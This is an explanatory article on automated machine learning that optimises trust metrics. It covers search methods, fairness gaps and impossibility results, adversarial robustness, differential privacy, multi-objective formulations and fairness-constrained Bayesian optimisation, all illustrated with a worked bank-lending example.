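# Automated design of trustworthy machine learning pipelines

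## Automated machine learning and the measures of trust it can optimise

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is the branch of machine learning that uses a search program to design predictive systems. A person supplies a dataset and a scoring method, and the program tries many designs and returns the one that scores best. *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) defines AutoML as automating all or part of the configuration of a learning program within a limited computing budget. For most of the field's history, the score was predictive accuracy. Since about 2019, researchers have also used trust metrics, which are numbers that represent properties relevant to whether people should rely on a model. The main properties are whether the model treats groups of people alike, whether slight tampering with its inputs changes its answers, and whether it reveals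 the data it learned from.

### The choices in a pipeline

A bank that wants a model to approve or refuse loan applications starts with a table of past loans. The table has one row per borrower, with columns for details such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, and a last column that records whether the borrower repaid. Some incomes are missing, so the bank has to fill them in, perhaps with the median. It may also rescale some columns and drop others. It then chooses a model, which could be a logistic regression, a forest of decision trees or a neural network. Each has hyperparameters, which are settings the bank fixes before training, such as the depth of a tree. Training then fits the model to the table. The trained model gives each new applicant a probability of repayment, and the bank has to choose the cut-off above which it approves the loan.

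The pipeline is the whole sequence of steps from raw table to decision. Choices at different steps interact. For example, rescaling matters a good deal to a model that measures distances between borrowers but hardly at all to a decision tree. Picking the best option at each step separately may therefore not give the best pipeline, so an AutoML system usually searches over complete configurations, called candidates.

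### How a search works

Any such search needs a search space (the set of all candidates it may try), a search strategy (the rule that picks the next candidate) and a way to score candidates. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) takes this division from earlier surveys of neural network design, and it also applies to whole pipelines. The search space deserves more attention than it tends to get, because no strategy can find a candidate outside it. If the bank wants the search to try a step that reweights past loans to reduce unfairness (a mitigation step), someone has to include that step in the search space.

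Because a model can memorise its training rows, the search trains each candidate on one part of the data and scores it on another, the validation set. The score from a single split can be high by chance, so searches usually use k-fold cross-validation. This divides the data into k equal parts, trains the candidate k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the k scores on the left-out parts. A separate portion, the test set, is kept out of the search and used only to evaluate the chosen model.

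Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, put the choice of model and the choice of hyperparameters into one formula, the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

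The task is to find the learning algorithm $A^{(j)}$ in the list $\mathcal{A}$, and the hyperparameter setting $\lambda$ valid for that algorithm, that give the lowest average loss $\mathcal{L}$ when the algorithm is trained on each of the k training parts and tested on the matching validation part. Thornton and colleagues made this searchable by treating the choice of algorithm as a top-level hyperparameter on which the others depend, so that tree depth, for example, is considered only when the search has picked a tree-based algorithm. Their search space included all 39 classification algorithms in the software package WEKA, along with its methods for selecting columns.

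The loss $\mathcal{L}$ in *Auto-WEKA* was the misclassification rate, which for the bank is the share of applicants about whom the model is wrong, but the formula allows other measures. A fairness gap or robustness score computed on the validation part can replace $\mathcal{L}$ or supplement it, either as a constraint or as a term in a weighted sum, without changing the rest of the method. Most work on trustworthy AutoML starts from this observation.

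The average loss is hard to optimise because it has no differentiable formula, each evaluation requires training a model k times, and the result is noisy. The common strategies cope with these problems in different ways.

Random search draws every setting independently from a user-specified range and keeps the best candidate. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, call it a "surprisingly strong baseline" and explain that it tends to beat a regular grid because it tries more values of each setting. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of that setting in nine training runs, while nine random draws test nine.

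Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to the scores gathered so far. The surrogate takes little compute to run and predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for every untried candidate. A common rule is to train the candidate with the highest expected improvement on the best score to date, which favours candidates with high predicted scores or uncertain predictions. The search then updates the surrogate with the new score and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

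Evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates, creates new ones by randomly changing a setting or mixing the settings of two parents, and keeps those that score best. It works well with candidates structured as trees or graphs. Bischl and colleagues warn that it often needs many evaluations, which is a drawback when each one requires a lot of computation.

Early stopping instead reduces the work of scoring each candidate. Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst, and trains the rest for longer, repeating this over several rounds. Starting with 27 candidates at one unit of training each, keeping the best third each round and tripling their training takes 108 units in total, compared with 729 for training all 27 in full. A candidate that improves slowly may be dropped too early, so Hyperband repeats the procedure with different numbers of starting candidates.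 Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Hyperband* that it could run more than ten times faster than popular Bayesian methods on a variety of problems. Both methods assume that the ranking after a little training resembles the final ranking. Anyone who ranks candidates by a fairness gap instead of error should check that assumption again.

Neural architecture search (NAS) adds the structure of a neural network to the things that vary: its layers, its operations and the connections between them. White and colleagues contrast it with ordinary hyperparameter search, where most settings are independent dials. An architecture is a graph with an operation at each node or on each connection. Their basic statement of the problem has two levels,

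$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w^{*}(a),\ a\right) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{*}(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a),$$

that is, find the architecture $a$ (here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of architectures) whose validation loss is lowest once training has found its best weights $w^{*}$. The spaces can be enormous. A popular shortcut is to search only for a small block, a cell, and stack copies of it, and even then one much-used space, DARTS, contains about $10^{18}$ architectures. Many NAS methods also let similar networks share trained weights, so that the search need not train each one from scratch. In those methods the strategy and the scoring are no longer separate parts. The bank would meet NAS if, say, it wanted a network to read scanned payslips.

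### Fairness gaps

To check for unequal treatment, the bank groups applicants by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race and compares what happens to each group. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that most research takes this group view rather than the individual view, which holds that similar people should get similar decisions. The two best-known group measures are demographic parity and equalised odds. Each requires certain rates to be equal across groups, and the corresponding gap measures how far a model is from meeting that requirement.

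The figures below are invented, and they assume that the bank knows who would repay. In practice, a bank never learns this about the people it refuses.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 30 |
| Would default, but approved | 8 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 36% |
| True positive rate (approved, among those who would repay) | 90% | 75% |
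| False positive rate (approved, among those who would default) | 20% | 10% |

The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates between the groups, here 62% minus 36%, or 26 percentage points. It does not depend on who would repay. The equalised odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate (approval among applicants who would repay) and false positive rate (approval among those who would default). These differences are 15 and 10 points, so the gap is 15 points.

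Demographic parity and equalised odds can conflict. A perfect model would approve only the 60 people in Group 1 and the 40 in Group 2 who would repay, giving an equalised odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 20 points. Weerts and colleagues show that when groups differ in their true rates, a perfect predictor cannot satisfy demographic parity. They describe equalised odds as preserving the status quo in the recorded outcomes, including any bias in them, and demographic parity as pushing against it. Suppose Group 2 repaid less often because the bank used to charge it higher interest. The bank would then have partly caused the lower repayment rate in the table, and a model with no equalised odds gap would still reproduce it. Choosing which measure to optimise therefore requires a judgement about the history behind the data, which is not available to the search.

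### Attacks and robust accuracy

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an admissible modified input intended to cause a wrong prediction. For example, a loan applicant who would default, and whom the model correctly refuses, might get the loan by raising her stated income by 3 per cent. Changes to images can be even smaller. The One Pixel Attack, which Dong and colleagues describe, uses evolutionary search to find the position and colour of a very few pixels that are enough to change a classifier's prediction.

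What counts as "admissible" depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker can change and by how much. The bank might assume that applicants can overstate their income by up to 5 per cent but cannot alter their credit bureau records. Without such a limit the idea is meaningless, because an attacker who could rewrite the entire application could always get a different answer.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the threat model. In the table above, the model is right about 170 of 200 applicants, an ordinary accuracy of 85 per cent. If 20 of the 86 people it correctly refuses could get approved by overstating their income within the limit, robust accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. A weak attack fails on some inputs where a stronger one would succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the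 true value for that threat model.

Adversarial training tries to raise robust accuracy by training on attacked inputs. Dong and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. With $r$ for the attacker's change and $R$ for the set of changes that the threat model allows, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{r \in R}\ \ell\left(f_{\theta}(x + r),\ y\right)\right].$$

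The inner maximisation finds the permitted change that most worsens the prediction for an applicant $x$ with true outcome $y$. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to keep the average loss $\ell$ small under these changes. For the bank, this means raising the incomes of past defaulters by up to 5 per cent during training, using the increases that most worsen the current model's predictions, while keeping the label "defaulted". An attack algorithm only approximates the inner maximum, and running one throughout training increases the computation needed for each candidate.

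### Differential privacy

A trained model can leak its data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training table, and a borrower who once defaulted has good reason to mind. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two tables $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and for any set $S$ of possible results,

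$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

If $\delta$, a small allowance for failure, is zero and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any result of training is at most about 1.1 times as likely with the borrower's record in the table as without it, so an attacker who sees the model learns almost nothing about whether the record was included. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor is about 148, and the formal guarantee is weak. The standard way to train a neural network under such a guarantee is to cap the influence of each record at every step and add random noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

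A search must obtain $\varepsilon$ differently from the other trust metrics. The bank estimates a fairness gap or robust accuracy by running the trained model on held-out data. It calculates $\varepsilon$ from the training procedure (the amount of noise and the number of steps), and no test on held-out applicants can establish it.

### From accuracy to trust metrics to agents

NAS is older than the term AutoML. White and colleagues trace it to the late 1980s, though it drew wide attention only after a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. Among systems that assemble whole pipelines, Weerts and colleagues list Particle Swarm Model Selection, from 2009, as a forerunner of Auto-WEKA. Auto-sklearn followed in 2015, using results from earlier datasets to guide its search and combining several candidates into a final model. These systems optimised predictive performance. TPOT (2016), which builds pipelines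 by evolutionary search, balanced performance against pipeline size, so methods for handling two objectives at once existed before anyone applied them to fairness.

According to Weerts and colleagues, in 2019 Pfisterer and others proposed AutoXGBoostMC, a system that could tune for fairness, robustness and interpretability as well as performance, and Chakraborty and others tuned hyperparameters for fairness. In 2020 and 2021, researchers adapted successive halving and Hyperband to include fairness as a second objective, and added fairness constraints to Bayesian optimisation. Security researchers began to evolve network architectures, selecting for accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Dong and colleagues follow this work up to 2026.

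Language models entered the field in 2023 with systems such as MLCopilot and AutoML-GPT, both cited in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026). By 2025 programs were running a tree search over code written by a language model, so the search could cover anything the model could program instead of a fixed set of components. The outer search program may already be unnecessary. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) let a single coding agent write, run and revise pipelines for 24 hours. It reached medal standard 55.7 per cent of the time on 14 tasks from MLE-bench, which ranks agents against human competitors by each task's own performance score. On this benchmark the newest systems optimise a single performance score, as *Auto-WEKA* did, and no trust metric.

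### What AutoML leaves to people

Weerts and colleagues divide a machine learning project into five stages: understanding the problem, understanding and preparing the data, modelling, evaluation against real-world requirements, and deployment. AutoML mostly covers modelling. Yao and colleagues give it nearly the same scope, and say that one benefit of automation is that people can spend more time on problem definition, data collection and deployment. Some projects automate some data preparation and parts of deployment, and coding agents routinely inspect and clean data. However, the agent that Brilliantov and colleagues tested received its task description and data ready-made, and was judged by hidden test scores.

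The stages outside modelling matter at least as much for trust as modelling itself. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a municipality that could use machine learning either to detect fraud in welfare applications or to find people who qualify for welfare but have never applied. Searching over pipelines does not address that choice. At the bank, someone has to decide whether a loan repaid three months late counts as repaid, whether a loan officer may overrule the model, and which gap, between which groups, the bank will accept.

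## Turning a trust requirement into a search objective

If the bank has chosen a fairness gap to measure, it can include that gap in the search in three ways. Reducing the gap usually lowers accuracy, so there is usually no single candidate that is best on both. The bank can set a limit on the gap and maximise accuracy within it (a constraint), or combine error and the gap into one score (a weighted sum). It can also ask for the Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, and have a person choose from it. The three methods can return different models from the same list of candidates.

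### Four candidates

Take a search that has trained four candidates, with invented scores. Error is one minus accuracy.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Error | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.815 | 0.185 | 0.07 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of these four dominates another, because accuracy falls and the gap shrinks at each step from A to B to D to C. All four are therefore on the Pareto front.

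For the weighted sum, the bank picks a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the search minimises

$$w \times \text{error} + (1-w) \times \text{gap}.$$

At $w = 0.9$, A scores $0.9 \times 0.14 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.144$. The other scores are calculated the same way, and the lowest score in each row is best.

| Weight $w$ | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1440 | 0.1530 | 0.1820 | 0.1735 | A |
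| 0.8 | 0.1480 | 0.1460 | 0.1640 | 0.1620 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.1600 | 0.1250 | 0.1100 | 0.1275 | C |

A has the lowest score when $w$ is above about 0.82, B when $w$ is between about 0.64 and 0.82, and C when $w$ is below about 0.64. D doesn't have the lowest score at any weight.

On a plot with error along the bottom and the gap up the side, D lies above the straight line from B to C. D's error of 0.185 is five-eighths of the way from B to C, where the line is at a gap of $0.09 - \tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.07 \approx 0.046$, and D's gap is 0.07. The weighted score of the point on the line directly below D is an average of B's and C's scores, so at least one of B and C scores as well as that point or better. D has the same error as the point but a larger gap, so it scores worse whenever the gap has any weight. In that case B or C beats D, and if the gap has no weight, A wins.

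*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, gives the general result that no combination of weights reaches a point on a non-convex part of the front, such as D. Weights can reach every point on the front if the search space and all the objectives are convex, but this is not guaranteed for a list of trained pipelines.

The constraint "gap at most 0.07" does select D. It rules out A and B, and D is more accurate than C.

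A bank that misses D can still match its accuracy on average, with a gap of at most 0.046, by sending each applicant to B with probability three-eighths and to C otherwise. But chance would then decide the loan of anyone on whom B and C disagree, and Weerts and colleagues regard randomised predictions as undesirable in many real applications. A bank that wants one fixed model has a reason to want D.

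Another way of using weights, the Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) method, can find D. It measures how far each candidate falls short of the best value on each objective, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. The best values here are an error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.02. With equal weights, the method selects D, whose larger shortfall is 0.05, against 0.06 for C, 0.07 for B and 0.16 for A. According to *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022), varying the weights in this method can recover the complete front.

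### What speaks for each formulation

The weighted sum is popular because it leaves one number to minimise, so any ordinary search strategy works unchanged. The weight is hard to choose, however. Setting $w = 0.8$ means that one point of accuracy is worth four points of gap, and few people at a bank could say whether they agree with that. The trade-off also depends on the units, which matters when the second objective is something like training time. The 2022 overview reports that researchers generally recommend rescaling objectives to the range 0 to 1, but that most publications on multi-objective hyperparameter search ignore the issue or deal with it ad hoc.

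Trying many weights instead of choosing one works poorly. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) points out that evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced solutions, even for convex problems. In the example, the eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 select C seven times and A and B twice each.

A constraint is easier to state and to check, because the gap is either under the limit or not. It also gives the bank one model, and Weerts and colleagues count simpler model selection and simpler communication of results in its favour. The search minimises error subject to $\text{gap} \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit, not the privacy parameter. By varying the limit, a search can reach non-convex parts of the front, though *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes this as more computationally demanding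 than weighting. Constrained Bayesian optimisation is one way to run such a search.

The bank has to choose the limit before it knows what is achievable. A limit of 0.01 rules out all four candidates. With a limit of 0.07, the bank gets D but doesn't learn that giving up another 1.5 points of accuracy would cut the gap from 7 points to 2 (candidate C), or that relaxing the limit by 2 points would gain 2.5 points of accuracy (candidate B). Weerts and colleagues object that a constraint turns the goal into finding the best model that is still ethically or legally allowed, and so ignores models with a better trade-off.

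They prefer the front because people revise their idea of what is fair as they see results, and a front lets them do so without starting again. If the bank later tightens its limit from 0.07 to 0.05, it can pick C from the front it already has. If it had only D, it might have to repeat the whole search. AutoML.org, a site of research groups in Freiburg, Hannover and Tübingen, makes a similar case on its page *Fairness*, arguing that only the domain expert can know a model's downstream implications.

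Someone still has to choose from the front, and with more than two or three objectives it becomes hard to draw and even harder to compare. The search also needs a way to compare fronts, usually by hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more objectives) that a front dominates, up to a chosen reference point. D adds a rectangle 0.015 wide and 0.02 high to this area, so it gets some credit under hypervolume but none under a weighted sum.

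For the bank, a front seems better while people are still working out what they want. A constraint makes more sense once a real limit exists, for instance in the bank's lending policy. Weerts and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that the search maps the front only in the region people would accept and uses no computation on accurate but ethically doubtful models.

A smaller gap does not necessarily leave anyone better off, because a gap also shrinks when the better-treated group does worse. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) examine a different Pareto front, whose objectives are the prediction losses of the separate groups. They trained logistic regression models on three samples of US employment data, added a penalty for unfairness, and varied its strength. In all three samples, the resulting models departed clearly from this front, which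 means a model could have served men or women better without serving the other group worse.

The proposed remedy, BADR, works on two levels. The lower level trains a model on a weighted sum of the group losses, which under mild conditions keeps the model on the front. The upper level adjusts the group weights to minimise the user's chosen fairness metric. In experiments, BADR achieved better values of the chosen metric than other methods that stay on the front, such as minimising the worst-off group's loss, without lowering test accuracy. The bank could apply the same idea more simply by recording each group's error next to the gap, to see how a candidate achieved its score.

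### Choosing the metric

So far, "the gap" has meant a single measure that someone has already chosen, but there are many to choose from. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) cite a count of 109 proposed fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used, and note that nearly half of the studies on mitigating unfairness rely on just one.

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict whenever groups differ in their base rates, the share of people who would repay. If two groups have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, a perfect predictor has an equalised odds gap of 0 but a demographic parity gap of 30 points.

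If the demographic parity gap must instead be 0, the bank might approve 35 people in each group. In Group 1, it would approve 35 of the 50 who would repay, and in Group 2, all 20 who would repay plus 15 who would default. The true positive rates are then 70 and 100 per cent, so the equalised odds gap is 30 points. The bank makes 30 mistakes in 200 decisions, the fewest possible for any model that approves equal shares of these two groups.

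The conflict does not depend on perfect prediction. A group's approval rate is its base rate $p$ times the true positive rate (TPR), plus $1-p$ times the false positive rate (FPR). If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, as equalised odds requires, the difference in approval rates comes to

$$(p_1 - p_2)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

If two groups have base rates of repayment of 50 and 20 per cent, and the model has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80 per cent and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10 per cent for both, their approval rates differ by 21 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make it useless.

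Two impossibility results concern other pairs of requirements. Both grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing in both groups, because about the same share of defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

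Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings had to be true together. She calls the property that Northpointe defended predictive parity: the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that turn out correct, is equal across groups. She then derived an equation that ties it to the error rates within any group,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}),$$

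where FNR, the false negative rate, is one minus the true positive rate. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the false positive rates have to differ as well. For the bank, take a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the false positive rates are 20 and 5 per cent. A useful model can escape only if nobody it approves defaults, which makes both false positive rates zero. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have had both predictive parity and equal error rates.

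Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores. They state three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 70 per cent, 70 per cent turn out positive.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
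- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If all three nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a larger search space or a longer run won't avoid it. If the bank sets tight limits on all three conditions and its groups' base rates differ substantially, the search will return either nothing or candidates that met the limits by chance on the validation data. Comparing base rates first takes minutes and could keep the bank from running a search that cannot succeed.

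### Choosing the groups and the threshold

A fairness gap also depends on which groups it compares. Luo and colleagues report that experts usually assess a single protected feature such as sex, or sex along with race and age, and tend to apply the same metric to each. Improving a metric for one feature can worsen it for another. A model may also treat women and older applicants well on average and still fail older women. Weerts and colleagues add that the subgroups a system will fail are often hard to anticipate, so people tend to discover them after the harm has occurred.

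Many developers take their threshold from the "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate of the disadvantaged group should be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim) traces the rule to guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 for employment tests. It was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test of discrimination.

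It is also a crude measure. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 per cent of white and 1.5 per cent of black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 per cent. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points. The ratio also doesn't depend on sample size. Hiring 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women gives the same ratio as hiring 30 of 100 and 20 of 100, but in the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result and suggest discrimination against men.

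In court, a low ratio can at most open an inquiry, and the employer may then justify the practice. When a search uses the ratio as a constraint, the program discards every candidate below the threshold without considering any justification, and keeps the most accurate of the rest. A bank that adopts 80 per cent as the threshold for its loans is borrowing from US employment enforcement, and still has to explain why that number suits lending.

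### Whether fairness can be automated

Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, and they nevertheless recommend fairness-aware search as a tool. (They avoid the phrase "fair AutoML" because it suggests a guarantee.)

They argue that search lowers the barrier to entry. Fairness work is often neglected when time and expertise are short, and a program that quickly builds and scores many pipelines reduces the need for both. Search also offers a declarative interface. A lending expert can state a goal, such as a limit on the gap between certain groups, without knowing which mitigation step achieves it. The search process can also be reused for new problems. A model that treats mortgage applicants fairly in one country may be unfair to credit card applicants in another, but the bank can run the same search with new data and new objectives.

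They counter that every metric simplifies. Demographic parity constrains the share of each group the bank approves, but not which people it approves, so a model can satisfy it and still harm the group the metric was meant to help. Much harm also arises outside modelling. A court, for example, could reduce the damage from false positives without changing the model by sending people rated high-risk to a community programme instead of jail.

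Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that most of these objections apply equally to tuning a model by hand against the same gap. The objection specific to automation is that people over-trust the system's suggestions and may assume it has optimised the right thing. Raghavan and Kim similarly worry that automated optimisation fixes the trade-off beforehand and leaves the developer with little idea of what the program rejected, whereas industrial psychologists have long compared selection tests by weighing validity against adverse impact case by case. This worry applies more strongly to a constraint or a weighted sum than to a Pareto front, which shows the developer the alternatives.

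Much then depends on how people use the time they save. Weerts and colleagues hope that a faster cycle will lead to more rounds of discussion about metrics and data, but they also say that knowledge of how people use AutoML systems is limited. They propose designing the software to make users stop and think, for instance by warning them before the search begins if groups are very small or have very different base rates. That seems sensible, though users could easily end up ignoring the warnings.

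### Eliciting preferences

If people are to make the choice, someone has to find out what they want. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) makes this part of the search. The algorithms being tuned each return a front of models, so the search has to evaluate fronts, and few users know which mathematical measure of a front matches their preferences.

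Their method runs a small random sample of configurations and asks the user which front she prefers in each of several pairs. It uses her answers to learn a utility function that scores any front, and an ordinary hyperparameter search then maximises that score. In a case study on accuracy and energy use, the method produced substantially better fronts than a search using a measure the user had chosen wrongly, and did about as well as a search using one an expert had chosen correctly. Nobody in that study had to weigh one group's interests against another's. With fairness, people may give opposite answers to the same comparison, and a single utility function fitted to all their answers would hide the disagreement.

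In its health-care example, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) selects a separate configuration for each kind of stakeholder. Each configuration is the one that does best on that stakeholder's fairness metric while keeping accuracy within 5 points of a model trained without fairness terms. The configuration for health-care providers reached 82.26 per cent accuracy, the one for public health officials 84.56 per cent and the one for patient advocates 86 per cent. Each puts all of the fairness weight on one stakeholder's metric, so a hospital that can deploy only one model still has to decide which stakeholder's metric to prioritize.

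Luo and colleagues let 26 people without AI expertise choose the features, metrics and thresholds themselves. In individual sessions, participants used a prototype tool and thought aloud as they worked. The study used a standard German credit rating dataset with 1,000 records and 20 features, two of which, age and gender, are legally protected. Participants cared about many features beyond the protected ones, matched different metrics to different features, and sometimes preferred to design their own metric. Their thresholds varied but were stricter than those experts typically use.

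A qualitative study of 26 people cannot show how common such views are among borrowers, but it suggests that applicants, if asked, would give a bank more and stricter requirements than its experts would set. If the bank entered them all into a search as constraints, there might be no feasible candidate, especially where base rates differ between groups. The bank would then have to go back to the applicants with a Pareto front and ask which requirement they would relax.

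## Searching for fairer models

Once the bank has chosen a gap and a way to include it in the objective, a search can help only if candidates of similar accuracy differ in that gap, and they often differ a great deal. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Perrone, Donini and colleagues trained random forests on the COMPAS data with many hyperparameter settings. Choosing a model with an accuracy of 0.67 instead of 0.69 cut the gap between groups from about 0.13 to 0.04. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues trained 10,000 configurations of five learning algorithms on each of three datasets and found that fairness varied widely at every level of performance.

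Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that perform alike but treat groups differently. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) describes how legal scholars in the US treat the search for a "less discriminatory algorithm" with comparable performance as a civil rights obligation. A lender that never searched for one might have trouble justifying that decision. Samad and colleagues, who work mainly on mortgage lending, argue that lenders with few resources should start by comparing whole families of models, such as logistic regression and random forests, before or instead of tuning the settings of one family.

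### Constrained Bayesian optimisation

FairBO, the method that Perrone and colleagues propose, treats the bank's limit on the gap as a constraint. Besides the usual surrogate for error, it fits another that predicts the gap. Both are Gaussian processes, which means that each prediction is a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The search then trains the candidate $x$ with the highest value of

$$\text{cEI}(x) = \text{EI}(x) \times P\left(c(x) \le \varepsilon\right),$$

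where $c(x)$ is the candidate's gap and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The first factor, the expected improvement, is the average amount by which $x$ should beat $f^{*}$, the lowest error so far among candidates within the limit. If the surrogate predicts an error with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, then

$$\text{EI}(x) = (f^{*}-\mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f^{*}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

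with $\Phi$ and $\phi$ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve.

As an invented example, suppose the bank's best candidate within a limit of 0.05 has an error of 0.20, and the search could try two new candidates.

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error (mean, spread) | 0.17, 0.02 | 0.19, 0.02 |
| Predicted gap (mean, spread) | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.02 |
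| Expected improvement | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Probability that the gap is at most 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Product | 0.0049 | 0.0097 |

An ordinary search would train X. FairBO trains Y, because X would probably break the limit.

At the start, there may be no candidate within the fairness limit, and so no $f^{*}$ to improve on. Until it finds such a candidate, FairBO maximises only the probability of meeting the limit, not the expected reduction in error. To handle several fairness limits at once, it can multiply the separate probabilities, which assumes independence, or reduce all the limits to a single yes-or-no signal.

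Perrone and colleagues tested FairBO on COMPAS, the German credit data and Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With a limit of 0.05 on the demographic parity gap, FairBO reached its best fair random forest on Adult five times faster than random search. One run on Adult shows why the search itself must include the constraint. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept returning to accurate candidates that broke the limit, and ended with no usable model. Random search found a model within the limit, but its accuracy of about 0.763 was the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

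They also compared FairBO with two multi-objective Bayesian methods given the same number of evaluations. The multi-objective methods found a better Pareto front overall, but FairBO found better models in the part of the front below the limit, as one would expect from their different objectives.

The more surprising comparison was between FairBO and algorithms built for fairness. FairBO tuned only the ordinary hyperparameters of a linear model. Every method had 100 tuning iterations and a limit of 0.1 on the demographic parity gap. The table gives the error of the best model each method found within that limit.

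| Method | Adult | German | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM (fairness constraint inside training) | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| FairBO | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
| SMOTE (rebalances the training data) | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Zafar (fairness constraint inside training) | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| FERM preprocessing (transforms the data) | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |

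FairBO came second on all three datasets, one or two points behind FERM. That is a good result for a method that does not change the training algorithm, and FERM works only for one class of models and one definition of fairness. But some of the other methods were weak. Adversarial debiasing had an error of 0.237 on Adult, exactly the same as a model that predicts a low income for everyone. The errors were also measured on the validation data used to pick each method's best model, so they are probably all a little too low.

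FairBO can also tune the specialised algorithms. Adversarial debiasing and the Zafar method were sensitive to their hyperparameters, and tuning these produced more accurate models within the fairness limit. FairBO usually found such models in fewer steps than random search or ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

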